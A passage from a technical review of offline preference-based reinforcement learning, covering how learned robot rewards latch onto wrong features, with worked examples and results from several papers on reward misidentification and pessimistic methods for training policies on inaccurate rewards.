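LEASE also worked almost as well with 20 comparisons as with 100, averaging 63.6 and 64.4 on locomotion with CQL. Liu and colleagues conclude that the rewards in these tasks are simple enough to learn from very few comparisons, but it may also be that some of the datasets hardly need a reward. Halfcheetah-medium-expert is a better test because wrong rewards clearly hurt performance there. IQL's scores of 59.1 and 60.2 on it with 100 comparisons are barely above the 56.5 it scored with zero reward in Li and colleagues' experiments, although the two studies used different code.

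Liu and colleagues blame the weak results on the medium-expert data, which they say are too narrow for the simulated segments to add much variety. That may explain why the pseudo-labels didn't help, but not why the starting point was so low, since IQL scored 91 with 2000 human comparisons on the same recordings.

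## Rewards that depend on the wrong features

Using 2000 comparisons instead of 100 helped greatly on halfcheetah-medium-expert, but on other tasks, even far more comparisons still produce a bad reward. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) fitted rewards to as many as 52,326 comparisons, and a robot arm trained on one of these rewards folded up and spun instead of reaching for its target. They call this problem reward misidentification, where a learned reward predicts held-out comparisons well but a policy optimised for it behaves badly.

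### How a wrong feature enters the reward

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, describe the simplest case. The true reward depends on only one of two features, but the two are correlated in the training data, so a network may use either to predict the reward.

Suppose that a robot arm should reach a target, and that the reward is a weighted sum of two inputs, closeness to the target and arm speed. In every comparison the preferred segment is closer, and it also happens to be faster, by a tenth as much. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the difference in its feature. If both weights start at zero, speed therefore always gets a tenth of the weight of closeness, although the labeller doesn't care about speed. The learned reward might be

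closeness + 0.1 × speed.

If both features lie between 0 and 1 in the recordings, speed contributes at most 0.1 and rarely affects which segment scores higher, so new comparisons from the same recordings are unlikely to reveal the error. A policy can't raise closeness above 1, but it may be able to move the arm much faster than it moves in the recordings. An arm that stays away from the target and spins at a speed of 20 earns 2 per step, while one that reaches the target at a recorded speed earns at most 1.1.

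Correlations in real data are weaker than this, and some pairs contradict them. But if only a few pairs do, correcting the weight on speed hardly lowers the loss.

A network can also use a relevant feature in the wrong way. Let d be the signed distance between a spoon and a patient's mouth, positive when the spoon is in front of the mouth. If the spoon is in front of the mouth in every recording, the rewards −d and −|d| are identical on all the data, but they differ once the spoon passes the mouth. At d = −0.2, with the spoon inside or behind the head, −|d| is −0.2 while −d is +0.2, which is higher than the reward of 0 for a spoon at the mouth.

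In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) found that a learned reward in a small grid world relied on misleading cues but still produced a good policy. The same reward would have failed in a world containing an object that destroys the goal, because it would have led the agent to that object.

### Accurate predictions and bad policies

Tien and colleagues used three main tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In the other two, a robot arm feeds a patient with a spoon or scratches an itch on a person's arm. The researchers recorded an expert policy while replacing between 0 and 100 percent of its actions with random ones. They then compared every possible pair of 324 whole trajectories, using the environment reward to decide the answers, which gives the 52,326 comparisons. After fitting a reward network to the answers, they froze it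 and trained policies on it for a million steps of live trials. The results are averages over three runs:

| Task | Test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with environment reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Poor policy training can't explain these failures, because Tien and colleagues found that the successful policies got lower learned rewards than the bad ones. On Reacher, the total learned reward was 45.0 for the spinning arm and 3.4 for the policy trained on the environment reward. The totals for the bad and successful policies were 277 and 124, respectively, for feeding, and 16.6 and 10.3 for scratching.

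The high test accuracy is less impressive than it looks because the test pairs came from 60 new trajectories with the same mixture of expert and random actions. If the six noise levels were equally common, about 85 percent of the pairs had different levels, so a network could answer most pairs correctly by telling skilled from clumsy movement.

To find the features responsible, the researchers calculated, at every step of a trajectory, how much a slight change in each input would change the learned reward. The environment reward in Reacher depends only on the distance to the target and the size of the torques. But in the training data, states with a high reward also had slightly higher joint speeds, and the network gave speed a small positive weight. Spinning raises joint speed far above the recorded values, so the speed term dominated the total despite its small weight. The network also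 rewarded an increase in one component of the distance to the target, and torque at one joint, which it should have penalised. It correctly ranked a recorded trajectory with a folded arm below a successful reach, but ranked both below a trajectory in which the arm folded and then spun.

In the feeding recordings, nearly every spoon approaches the mouth from the front. The network learned to reduce the signed difference between spoon and mouth, as in the −d example, so the robot moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it. The scratching reward had the same kind of error and also favoured movement at the last two joints of the robot's arm, so the end of the arm turned in circles near the itch without scratching it.

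### Distractors, noise and hidden causes

A distractor feature is an input that has no effect on the true reward. In Reacher, the distractors include joint angles, joint speeds and the target's coordinates. Removing all of them greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost in proportion to the number that remained. Removing distractors didn't help in the feeding task, because the main error there involves the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which does affect the true reward.

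The scratching task was harder still. Success requires touching the itch, moving far enough from the previous point of contact, and not pressing too hard. The network's inputs contained all the information needed to check these conditions, but reward learning failed even with more comparisons, a larger network, perfect labels and no distractors. Performance improved sharply only when the researchers added an input indicating whether a scratch had just occurred. A team can add such an input only if it already knows which combination of features matters.

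Tien and colleagues also tested four of the labelling errors from B-Pref: inconsistent choices, short-sightedness, skipped pairs, and labels flipped at random 10 percent of the time. All four made the policies much worse while test accuracy stayed high. With inconsistent choices or skipped pairs, test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels. In one experiment, inconsistent choices mislabelled fewer than 3 percent of the comparisons, and adding comparisons with about the same share of errors made the policy worse.

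With unlimited answers, random flips can't reverse a preference between recorded segments, but the answers still don't determine the reward for behaviour outside the recordings. In the feeding task, the reward fitted to inconsistent labels was closer to the environment reward on recorded states than the one fitted to perfect labels (distances of 0.136 and 0.165, where 0 means that the rewards agree). On the states that policies visited during training, it was further away (0.164 against 0.130). Larger reward networks also matched the environment reward better on the recordings and worse elsewhere.

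A reward network's inputs sometimes leave out what the labeller is judging. When Tien and colleagues removed information about the food from the reward network's inputs in a robot feeding task, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and success fell from 97 to 4 percent. A policy with the same limited inputs succeeded 99 percent of the time when it trained on the environment reward, so the task could be done without that information. Inputs that are sufficient for controlling a robot may therefore be insufficient for learning what people want from it.

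The 97 percent in this experiment is far above the 60 percent in the main feeding experiment, although both reward networks had information about the food. The feeding results evidently depend heavily on training details, so the size of the gap between results with full and partial information may not be reliable.

### Why more comparisons may not help

The researchers also fitted rewards to smaller sets of comparisons. They added the HalfCheetah running task as a further test. These are the success rates in percent:

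| Task | 780 comparisons | 7,140 | 52,326 | Environment reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 4.0 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 82.7 |
| Feeding | 5.7 | 43.7 | 60.3 | 99.0 |
| Itch scratching | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 97.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 39.7 | 64.7 | 33.0 | 86.0 |

More comparisons clearly helped with feeding. For scratching, they raised test accuracy from 87 to 93 percent but hardly changed the policy's success. The drop at the end of the HalfCheetah row occurred because policy training failed to find the better behaviour, even though the learned reward correctly ranked it higher. With 52,326 comparisons, the learned reward totalled 816 for the policy trained on the environment reward and only 191 for the policy trained on the learned reward. The reward for running forward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which may be why it was easier to learn.

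The data also grew less than the number of comparisons suggests. The three sets contain every pair of 40, 120 and 324 trajectories, so 67 times as many comparisons came from only eight times as many trajectories. All the trajectories mixed the same expert's actions with random ones. Another thousand trajectories in which the spoon approaches from the front would not teach the network that a spoon behind the head is bad, but a few comparisons that include that position might.

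McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, varied which behaviour the comparisons covered while keeping the number of comparisons the same. They trained a HalfCheetah agent and its reward together, using scripted labels from the environment reward instead of human answers. They then froze the learned reward and trained new agents on it from scratch. When the first agent practised more between rounds of comparisons, it performed better, but the new agents performed worse. The researchers suspect that the comparisons came to cover mostly good running, leaving the reward unreliable for the clumsy movements a new agent starts with.

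Very large datasets can have the same gap. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) tested Robometer, a reward model pretrained on recordings of many robots. On a cup-stacking task, the model predicted the task to be about half done before any cup had moved, apparently because some cups in view were already stacked. Live training with this reward cut the robot's success rate from 45 to 5 percent. The researchers then adapted the model with five or ten extra trajectories per task, most of them deliberate failures or attempts by an existing policy. Average success over three tasks rose from 40 percent with the original model to between 60 and 73 percent, depending on the source of the trajectories.

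Another way to break a misleading correlation is to create new situations for people to judge. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) proposes training a policy for each of several possible rewards, running the policies in newly designed environments, and asking people to compare the results. An offline team without a simulator can only look for existing recordings in which the correlation doesn't hold.

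Collecting comparisons of the policy's own behaviour doesn't always fix the problem either. Tien and colleagues ran 50 rounds in which they sampled ten trajectories from the latest policy, added comparisons involving those trajectories, and briefly retrained the reward and the policy. The reward still predicted comparisons well, but the policy still performed badly. Christiano and colleagues had more success with fresh comparisons, so the amount of retraining in each round may matter.

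### What carries over to offline training

Tien and colleagues froze the reward and trained the policy through live trials, which allowed the policy to learn that spinning the arm fast earned a high reward. A pessimistic offline algorithm would assign a low value to joint speeds that never occur in the data, so it should prevent the most extreme exploitation of the reward, though they didn't test this.

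The researchers tried something similar to offline pessimism in live training. They trained a classifier to tell recorded behaviour from the policy's behaviour, and subtracted a penalty from the reward when the policy strayed from the recordings. Performance got worse, and the researchers think the agent exploited errors in the penalty as well. This is weak evidence against offline pessimism, because the live agent could visit states where the classifier was unreliable, which an offline agent can't do during training.

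Pessimism also does not protect against a wrong feature that varies within the recordings. Suppose some recorded segments show a careful reach and others show a fast swing past the target. If the learned reward overvalues speed, an offline algorithm can choose the swing, a behavior that is already in the data. The recordings of Tien and colleagues include trajectories of entirely random actions, so a policy could stay close to them and still behave badly.

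An offline policy can learn to rely on the wrong feature even when the rewards are correct. Gupta, Rudner and colleagues trained CQL on maze recordings in *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023). The goal was in the top-right corner in 6000 episodes and in a random place in 200. When the goal was elsewhere, the less successful agents still reached the top-right corner, even in difficult mazes.

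CQL matched its usual best score in half as many steps when it trained more often on transitions about which several value networks disagreed. In Enduro, a car-racing game, this also raised the final score by about 40 percent, and agents trained this way on 70 percent of the data beat agents trained in the usual way on all of it. Gupta and colleagues conclude that collecting more data is unlikely to help if the new data are as skewed as the old. Their method still needs some exceptions in the recordings, such as the 200 episodes with a random goal.

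### Asking labellers for reasons

A person who prefers a segment often knows why, but a comparison doesn't record the reason. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents ReCouPLe, a method that adds a short explanation to the comparison, such as "the cube is larger".

A network turns each segment into a list of numbers, or vector, φ. A language model whose weights stay fixed turns the task description into a vector θ and the labeller's reason into a vector ψ. The segment's reward is the dot product φ·θ, which multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. ReCouPLe splits φ into a part that lies along the reason and a remainder:

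φ_reason = (φ·ψ / ψ·ψ) ψ, and φ_rest = φ − φ_reason.

Taking the dot product of each part with θ splits the reward in the same way. For example, let ψ = (1, 0) and θ = (0.8, 0.6), and suppose that the labeller prefers segment A to segment B:

| Segment | φ | Reward along the reason | Remaining reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 1.6 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| B | (1, 3) | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

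The total wrongly favours B. ReCouPLe applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the reward along the reason, where A leads by 0.8, so training increases that lead. One version, ReCouPLe-EC, also penalises the squared difference between the remaining rewards, here (0.6 − 1.8)² = 1.44, which pushes them towards equality. A looser version, ReCouPLe-IC, only encourages the difference along the reason to exceed the remaining difference. Another penalty stops the reward along the reason from making up the entire total. The finished reward is still φ·θ, so it can label the offline dataset without anyone supplying reasons.

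Hwang and colleagues tested this on a simulated table with a large and a small cube, where the robot has to handle the larger one. In the training comparisons for picking, the larger cube is always red. For placing and pushing, it is always blue. The researchers then swapped the colours. In a separate test, they paired good and bad attempts at pushing a puck with different floor colours, and swapped those. The table shows the percentage of comparisons predicted correctly after the swap, with the last three methods trained on two tasks at once:

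| Test | Plain network, one task | Plain network, two tasks | ReCouPLe-EC | ReCouPLe-IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick, numerical inputs | 54.0 | 60.0 | 82.0 | 63.3 |
| Place, numerical inputs | 83.0 | 82.0 | 94.0 | 80.7 |
| Pick, images | 16.7 | 16.7 | 70.7 | 43.3 |
| Push, images | 61.0 | 67.3 | 98.7 | 92.7 |
| Puck, images | 23.3 | 36.7 | 71.3 | 79.3 |
| Puck with wall, images | 11.3 | 22.7 | 76.0 | 90.0 |

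The plain network scored 16.7 percent on picking from images, where guessing would give 50 percent, so it usually chose the smaller cube because of its colour. With the original colours, it had answered at least 83 percent correctly.

Adding reasons also improved scores more than adding comparisons did. On the picking task with numerical inputs, ReCouPLe-EC scored 73 percent with 200 comparisons per task, while the plain two-task network scored 69 percent with 2000. With 2000 comparisons, ReCouPLe-EC reached 91 percent. When only a quarter of 1000 comparisons per task had a reason, ReCouPLe-EC still scored 78 percent, compared with 82 percent when all of them did.

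Hwang and colleagues also used the learned rewards to label recordings of mixed quality and trained offline policies on them. This is more direct evidence about offline learning than the experiments of Tien and colleagues. After the colour swap, policies trained with ReCouPLe's rewards succeeded more often than those trained with rewards from a plain network fitted to the same two or four tasks, especially at picking and pulling. They also beat behaviour cloning. Rewards that depend on the wrong features can therefore harm a policy trained only on recordings. Prediction accuracy didn't fully explain the advantage, since with four training tasks ReCouPLe-EC predicted pulling comparisons less accurately than the plain network, at 86 against 91 percent.

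After training on three puck tasks with 2000 comparisons each, ReCouPLe-EC correctly predicted 66 percent of comparisons on a new fourth task, while the plain network correctly predicted 55 percent. Offline policies for that task also improved.

The colour-swap tests suit ReCouPLe because every one included a second task with the same reason and the opposite colour. If size and colour always go together, a network can store colour in the direction that is supposed to represent "the cube is larger". The formula does not prevent this, but the second task discourages it. A team with one dataset and one task may have nothing comparable, so reasons could help it much less.

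The labels were also cleaner than human ones would be, because a script produced every comparison and reason. For the cubes, the reason nearly repeats the task description, and the two segments differ mainly in which cube the robot handles. For the puck tasks, the script drew reasons from the components of the environment reward, favouring those that contributed most to the preference. ReCouPLe still worked with 16 different wordings of the reason, but the researchers didn't test reasons that were wrong. Someone who watches two hopper clips might mention the longer hop after choosing a clip for its steadier landing, and ReCouPLe would then tie the reward to the wrong feature more strongly than an ordinary comparison would.

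Labellers could instead say once which features matter. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) gives an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" to a language model, which marks the relevant entries in the robot's list of 19 state measurements. Training then adds random noise to the other entries and penalises any resulting change in the reward. This makes the reward less likely to depend on those entries, but keeps them as inputs in case the language model marked them wrongly. The method needed up to 4.7 times less data than earlier methods that use language, but it learns from demonstrations rather than preferences. Its penalty also wouldn't correct an error like the one involving the signed distance to the mouth, because that feature is relevant.

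## Training a policy on an inaccurate reward

Even with better inputs and labellers' reasons for their choices, a reward fitted to a few hundred comparisons will contain errors, and the policy has to train on it anyway. Offline algorithms such as CQL and IQL are designed to limit errors from actions that are not in the dataset, but they treat the reward label on every recorded transition as correct.

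Ordinary pessimistic methods treat every reward label in the offline dataset as equally reliable, which is reasonable when the labels come from a simulator. A learned reward model, however, may have to extrapolate to transitions that are common in the dataset but unlike any that people compared. A policy can therefore stay within the dataset and still optimize an incorrect reward.

### A stitched path that looks too good

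Tu and colleagues illustrate the danger with a six-state example. An agent starts in state 1 or 2, moves to state 3 or 4, and ends in state 5 or 6. The recorded data contain four trajectories: 1–3–5, 1–4–6, 2–4–5 and 2–4–6. In the comparisons, 1–3–5 was preferred to 1–4–6 and 2–4–6, while 2–4–5 was preferred to 1–4–6 and 1–3–5. The step from 4 to 5 has a true reward of 2, but the reward network predicts 3. Tu and colleagues specify only that step's reward, so the other numbers below are one choice that fits their description.

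| Step | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 to 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 to 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 to 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 to 6 | 0 | 0 |

The best path from state 1 is 1–3–5, with a return of 2.5. The path 1–4–5, which appears in no recording, has a true return of 2 but a return of 3 under the learned rewards.

A value-based algorithm works backwards, first giving state 4 a value of 3, the value of the better of its two exits. Moving from state 1 to state 4 is therefore also worth 3, compared with 2.5 for moving to state 3. The policy moves to state 4 and earns 2. Pessimism doesn't prevent this, because both steps of the stitched path occur in the data.

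The comparisons don't reveal the mistake either, because the learned rewards still predict all four answers correctly. Raising the step's reward from 2 to 3 even lowers the total loss from 0.80 to 0.50, since it increases the margin by which 2–4–5 outscores the two trajectories it was preferred to. Reward training can therefore produce this kind of overestimate.

Decision Transformer avoids the trap because it imitates recorded actions according to the return that followed them. In the recordings, moving from state 1 to state 3 led to a return of 2.5, while moving to state 4 led to a return of 0 because that trajectory ended in state 6. If the user asks for a return of 2.5, the model moves to state 3. Researchers usually consider its poor stitching a weakness.

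This protection has limits. No recorded trajectory from state 1 has a return of 3, so if a user asks for 3, the policy's choice of action is a guess. Imitation also relies on the learned returns of whole trajectories. Here people compared whole trajectories, so the learned returns are in the right order. In practice people compare short segments from a small part of the data, so the order may be wrong. And if the step from 4 to 5 had been worth 3, the stitched path would have been the best one, and imitation would have missed it.

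### Combining imitation with value estimates

Tu and colleagues' method, DTR, starts out as a Decision Transformer and gradually gives more weight to estimated values.

Three reward networks first label the offline dataset, and their rewards are normalised before being averaged. The order matters when the networks have different scales. Suppose one network's rewards have a standard deviation of 0.03, the other two have standard deviations of 0.01, and all three rank most transitions alike. The first network overestimates one transition by 0.06, or two of its standard deviations, while the others give that transition an average reward. Averaging first gives an overestimate of 0.02, which becomes 1.2 when divided by the averaged reward's standard deviation of about 0.017. Normalising first gives (2 + 0 + 0) / 3, or 0.67, which is almost half less than averaging first.

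The policy reads a window of 5 or 20 steps, depending on the dataset, along with the learned return still to come at each step. It predicts the recorded actions and, as an additional exercise, the recorded states. The imitation loss adds up the squared errors over the window:

L_DT = Σ (‖predicted state − recorded state‖² + ‖predicted action − recorded action‖²).

Two further networks estimate Q, the value of an action in a state. The complete policy loss is

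L = L_DT − λ Σ Q(state, predicted action), where λ = η / (average size of Q).

Dividing by the average size of Q makes the balance between the two terms independent of the reward scale. The weight η rises steadily from zero to η_max during training, so the policy first learns to imitate high-return trajectories and begins stitching only once it is close to them.

At test time, DTR tries five target returns, from half to twice the highest learned return in the dataset, and takes the resulting action with the highest Q. This procedure does not identify wrong reward labels. In the six-state example, a large enough η_max could still lead the policy onto the stitched path.

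Tu and colleagues tested DTR on nine locomotion datasets, each with 2000 crowd-sourced comparisons. The table shows some of the normalised scores. The IQL scores come from an earlier benchmark, and the rest are averages over five runs. The "constant weight" column gives the scores for DTR without the rising weight or the ensemble normalisation.

| Dataset | IQL | Decision Transformer | Constant weight | DTR |
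|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 50.8 | 49.8 | 81.3 | 90.7 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 87.1 | 67.0 | 84.5 | 92.5 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 94.3 | 111.3 | 109.4 | 109.5 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 67.3 | 51.1 | 79.3 | 80.8 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 91.0 | 68.7 | 78.2 | 91.9 |
| Average of nine datasets | 73.3 | 67.5 | 78.3 | 82.9 |

Nearly half of DTR's lead over IQL comes from hopper-medium, where DTR scores 90.7. This is weak evidence that DTR is robust to reward errors, because ATAC scored 94 there with a reward of zero, through the survival instinct alone. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, where wrong rewards hurt IQL, DTR and IQL score about the same.

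In the ablations on halfcheetah-medium-expert, the rising weight alone raised the score from 78.2 to 83.9, normalisation alone raised it to 87.6, and both together raised it to 91.9. The gains were smaller across all nine datasets, where the average score was 80.3 with the rising weight, 79.6 with normalisation and 82.9 with both. On walker2d-medium-replay, normalisation without the rising weight lowered the score from 79.3 to 65.4. Normalisation also clearly hurt performance when Tu and colleagues trained on the environment reward. It makes sense as a repair for flat, inaccurate rewards, which accurate rewards don't need.

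Recordings that nobody compared were useful even though their labels were extrapolated. When Tu and colleagues trained DTR only on the recordings in the preference dataset, its average score fell from 82.9 to 73.4, and its score on hopper-medium-replay fell from 92.5 to 49.0.

On six hand-manipulation datasets, DTR averaged 49.1, compared with 41.3 for Decision Transformer and 38.1 for IQL. But Decision Transformer did better on both pen datasets, scoring 104.6 to DTR's 86.6 on pen-cloned. The best balance between imitation and value evidently varies widely. Tu and colleagues set η_max separately for different tasks and datasets, from 0.001 for opening a door to 3 for hopper-medium-replay. A team without a simulator would have little basis for choosing η_max.

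### Planning for the worst plausible reward

DTR still trusts a single set of reward labels. A more direct approach is to keep every reward function that explains the comparisons about equally well, and choose a policy that does acceptably under all of them. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give this procedure:

1. Find the reward function with the highest likelihood given the comparisons.
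2. Form a set of all reward functions whose log-likelihood is within a margin ζ of that maximum.
3. Choose the policy π that maximises the smallest value, over all rewards r in the set, of J(π, r) − J(reference, r).

J(π, r) is the expected return of π under r, and the reference is a fixed behaviour, usually the recorded one. Step 3 subtracts the reference's return because comparisons determine only differences between rewards. Without the subtraction, the worst case could be a reward function that is lower everywhere.

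In the six-state example, let the path 1–3–5 be the reference. If the set of reward functions contains the true one, the stitched path's worst-case score relative to the reference is at most −0.5, because its true return is 0.5 lower. The reference scores 0 under every reward function, so the agent stays on 1–3–5.

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) construct a case in which plain maximum likelihood keeps failing no matter how many comparisons people make. An agent chooses once among four actions, and the reward is a weighted sum of each action's features. Two features matter, with true weights of −1 and 0.1. People compare actions 1 and 2 many times, but actions 2 and 3 only once. Action 3 is better than action 2, but under the Bradley–Terry model action 2 has a 27 percent chance of winning that one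 comparison.

Suppose it wins. Actions 1 and 2 differ only in the second feature, so comparing them provides no information about the first weight. The single unlucky answer therefore determines that weight, and maximum likelihood makes it as large as the model allows. The table shows the result for 10,000 comparisons of actions 1 and 2 with answers in the expected proportions. The last column gives each action's lowest reward within a margin ζ of 1.1.

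| Action | Features | True reward | Maximum likelihood | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 | −0.92 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | −1.02 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

Maximum likelihood picks action 1, which is nearly the worst, while the worst-case rule picks action 4, the best. Nobody compared action 4 with anything, but it differs from action 3 in the same way that action 1 differs from action 2, so the 10,000 comparisons provide good information about it. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss from maximum likelihood stays above 0.1 in this example, while the loss from the pessimistic version shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

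### The guarantee and its coverage condition

Zhan and colleagues extend the analysis from weighted sums to general reward models, including neural networks. Their theorem compares the learned policy with any target policy one cares to name. With probability at least 1 − δ,

J(target) − J(learned) ≤ C κ √(c log(M/δ) / N).

N is the number of comparisons, M measures the variety of reward functions the model can represent, and c is a constant. κ measures how hard it is to infer reward differences from people's choices. It grows quickly with the range of possible rewards, because people choose the better segment almost every time whether its reward is higher by 5 or by 10.

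Each candidate reward function has some error in its estimate of the difference between the target's return and the reference's. The coverage coefficient, C, is the largest ratio of this error to the typical error on the compared pairs, over all candidate reward functions. When C is small, any reward function that fits the compared pairs well must also estimate this difference accurately. If a reward function can fit every compared pair exactly and still get the difference wrong, C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

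When the target is the reference itself, C is zero, so the learned policy should be at least as good as the reference. This follows from step 3. The reference scores 0 under every reward function, so the chosen policy scores at least 0 in its worst case, and the true reward is one of the cases. Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend using the recorded behaviour as the reference.

The theorem assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward, that people answer according to the assumed preference model, and that the agent knows how actions change the state (the dynamics). A second version instead estimates the dynamics from the recordings, keeps a set of plausible dynamics alongside the set of plausible rewards, and adds another error term.

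The bound is too loose to help a team decide how many comparisons to collect. If segment rewards range from 0 to 3, κ is about 22. With 500 comparisons, C and c both equal to 1, and the logarithm equal to 5, the bound allows a shortfall of 2.2 out of a possible 3.

Covering each step of a good path is also not enough. If the trajectory 2–4–6 is removed from the data in the six-state example and people compare only whole trajectories, raising the reward for the step from 4 to 5 and lowering the reward for the step from 2 to 4 by the same amount leaves every recorded total unchanged. No number of comparisons can then show whether 1–4–5 is a good path, although both of its steps are in the data. With 2–4–6 back in the data, enough comparisons would show this, because the total for 1–4–5 equals the total for 1–4–6 plus the total for 2–4–5, minus the total for 2–4–6. Zhan and colleagues prove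 that covering each step is not enough in general, even when the true reward is a sum over steps. Ordinary offline reinforcement learning differs because its data contain a reward for each step.

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) give a similar theoretical result for language model training in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*. They report that the usual methods need comparisons covering the whole space of prompts and responses to reach the best policy, while pessimism about the reward makes learning from a fixed dataset efficient.

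Two methods for choosing questions, Sim-OPRL and OPRIDE (Yang, Hu and colleagues), also use a set of plausible rewards in their theory. According to *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the number of answers Sim-OPRL needs grows with 1/ε², where ε is the acceptable shortfall in the policy's performance due to reward errors, so halving the shortfall takes four times as many answers.

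### Practical approximations

Step 3 is computationally hard in general, because every candidate policy requires a search for its own worst reward function. Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the strict margin with a penalty on poorly fitting rewards. Tu and colleagues prove a guarantee for an algorithm that uses a reward set, but the guarantee doesn't apply to DTR, the method they tested. They acknowledge that DTR doesn't build a reward set, because one is hard to construct for neural networks.

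Zhu and colleagues propose CQL, IQL and ATAC as approximations for neural networks. They are sensible substitutes when people have compared most of the data, but not when people have compared only one percent of it.

*A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue et al., 2025) presents UA-PbRL, which learns a distribution over possible rewards for each step. It uses a Beta distribution to describe how often a trajectory would beat an average one, starting from one assumed win and one assumed loss. A trajectory that wins three of four comparisons has an estimated winning chance of 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.18. If it wins 30 of 40, the estimate is 0.74 and the standard deviation is 0.07.

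The policy then maximises its average return over the worst outcomes instead of over all outcomes. Xu, Yue and colleagues tested this in simulators with a risky region, where random noise disturbs the agent's movements. They compared it with a version that learns one reward per step and maximises the ordinary average:

| Task | Average return, ordinary | Average return, UA-PbRL | Worst tenth, ordinary | Worst tenth, UA-PbRL |
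|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze 1 | 30.8 | 32.6 | −60.0 | −16.6 |
| Maze 2 | 63.2 | 65.4 | 42.3 | 53.1 |
| Maze 3 | 64.2 | 70.3 | 22.7 | 48.9 |
| Ant | −1814.6 | −1896.2 | −3092.0 | −2215.3 |
| Swimmer | −2821.7 | −2912.8 | −4512.8 | −3498.2 |

The worst outcomes improved on every task, though the maze results varied widely between runs. In the ant task, the robot spent 22 steps per episode in the risky region instead of 58. These tests don't separate caution about uncertain rewards from caution about dangerous dynamics, because the risky region has more of both. The scripted labels also took risky steps into account, so they partly favoured avoiding the region. With a few hundred independent pairs, most segments receive only one vote, so vote counts can't be used to tell well-understood behaviour from poorly understood behaviour.

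**Restricted actions.** *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions* (Xu, Suresh and colleagues, 2024) introduces PRC, which first trains a policy to copy the recorded actions. The final policy can then change each component of the copied action by at most r. If the copied torques for the hopper are 0.3, −0.5 and 0.9 and r is 0.2, the final policy can choose torques from 0.1 to 0.5, −0.7 to −0.3, and 0.7 to 1 (the torque limit).

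Across nine locomotion datasets, PRC averaged 74.4, compared with 65.3 for IQL with the same learned reward and 48.8 for pure copying. A softer version, which penalises the policy for departing from the recorded behaviour, scored 58.9, only slightly better than training with no restriction (57.9). In several of the unrestricted and softly restricted runs, the return under the learned reward rose while the true return fell. In the PRC examples shown, the two moved together.

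The experiments were easier than a fully offline test with scarce labels. They used a million scripted comparisons per dataset and reported the scores of the best policy found during training. The policy also practised in the simulator, a step that the journal version, *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning on Explicitly Constrained Policies* (2025), calls online reinforcement learning. The results are good evidence that a hard limit reduces exploitation of a frozen reward, but they don't show how well PRC works with a few hundred human answers.

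A limit on actions also can't correct a wrong label on a common action. In the six-state example, half the recordings from state 1 go to state 4, so the limit would allow the stitched path. The box around the copied action can also be in the wrong place when the recordings contain two good choices. If half the trajectories pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a policy trained to minimise squared error will learn the average action and aim at the obstacle.

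**Worst-case direct optimisation.** Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward network. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning* (Ahmed, Wang and Wang, 2026) adds pessimism by subtracting an uncertainty κ(s, a) from each action's implied reward. This κ is unrelated to the one in Zhan and colleagues' theorem. The new policy is the ordinary DPO policy with each action's probability multiplied by exp(−κ(s, a)/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1, where β controls how close the policy stays to its starting point.

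For example, suppose β is 0.5 and DPO chooses a rarely compared action 70 percent of the time and a frequently compared one 30 percent of the time. If their uncertainties are 1.0 and 0.2, the multipliers are 0.135 and 0.670, and the probabilities become 32 and 68 percent. Ahmed and colleagues calculate the uncertainties from a graph that links actions people have compared. An action's uncertainty is high if few comparisons connect it to the others. The calculation requires a connected graph for each state, so it doesn't carry over directly to continuous torques, where the same action rarely occurs twice.

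In a small grid world, the robust version earned a return of 0.609, compared with 0.570 for DPO, and had 73 percent fewer violations of a safety constraint. A related adjustment to a small language model left its accuracy at predicting preferences unchanged at 58 percent, so the only evidence of a benefit comes from the grid world.

### What caution costs

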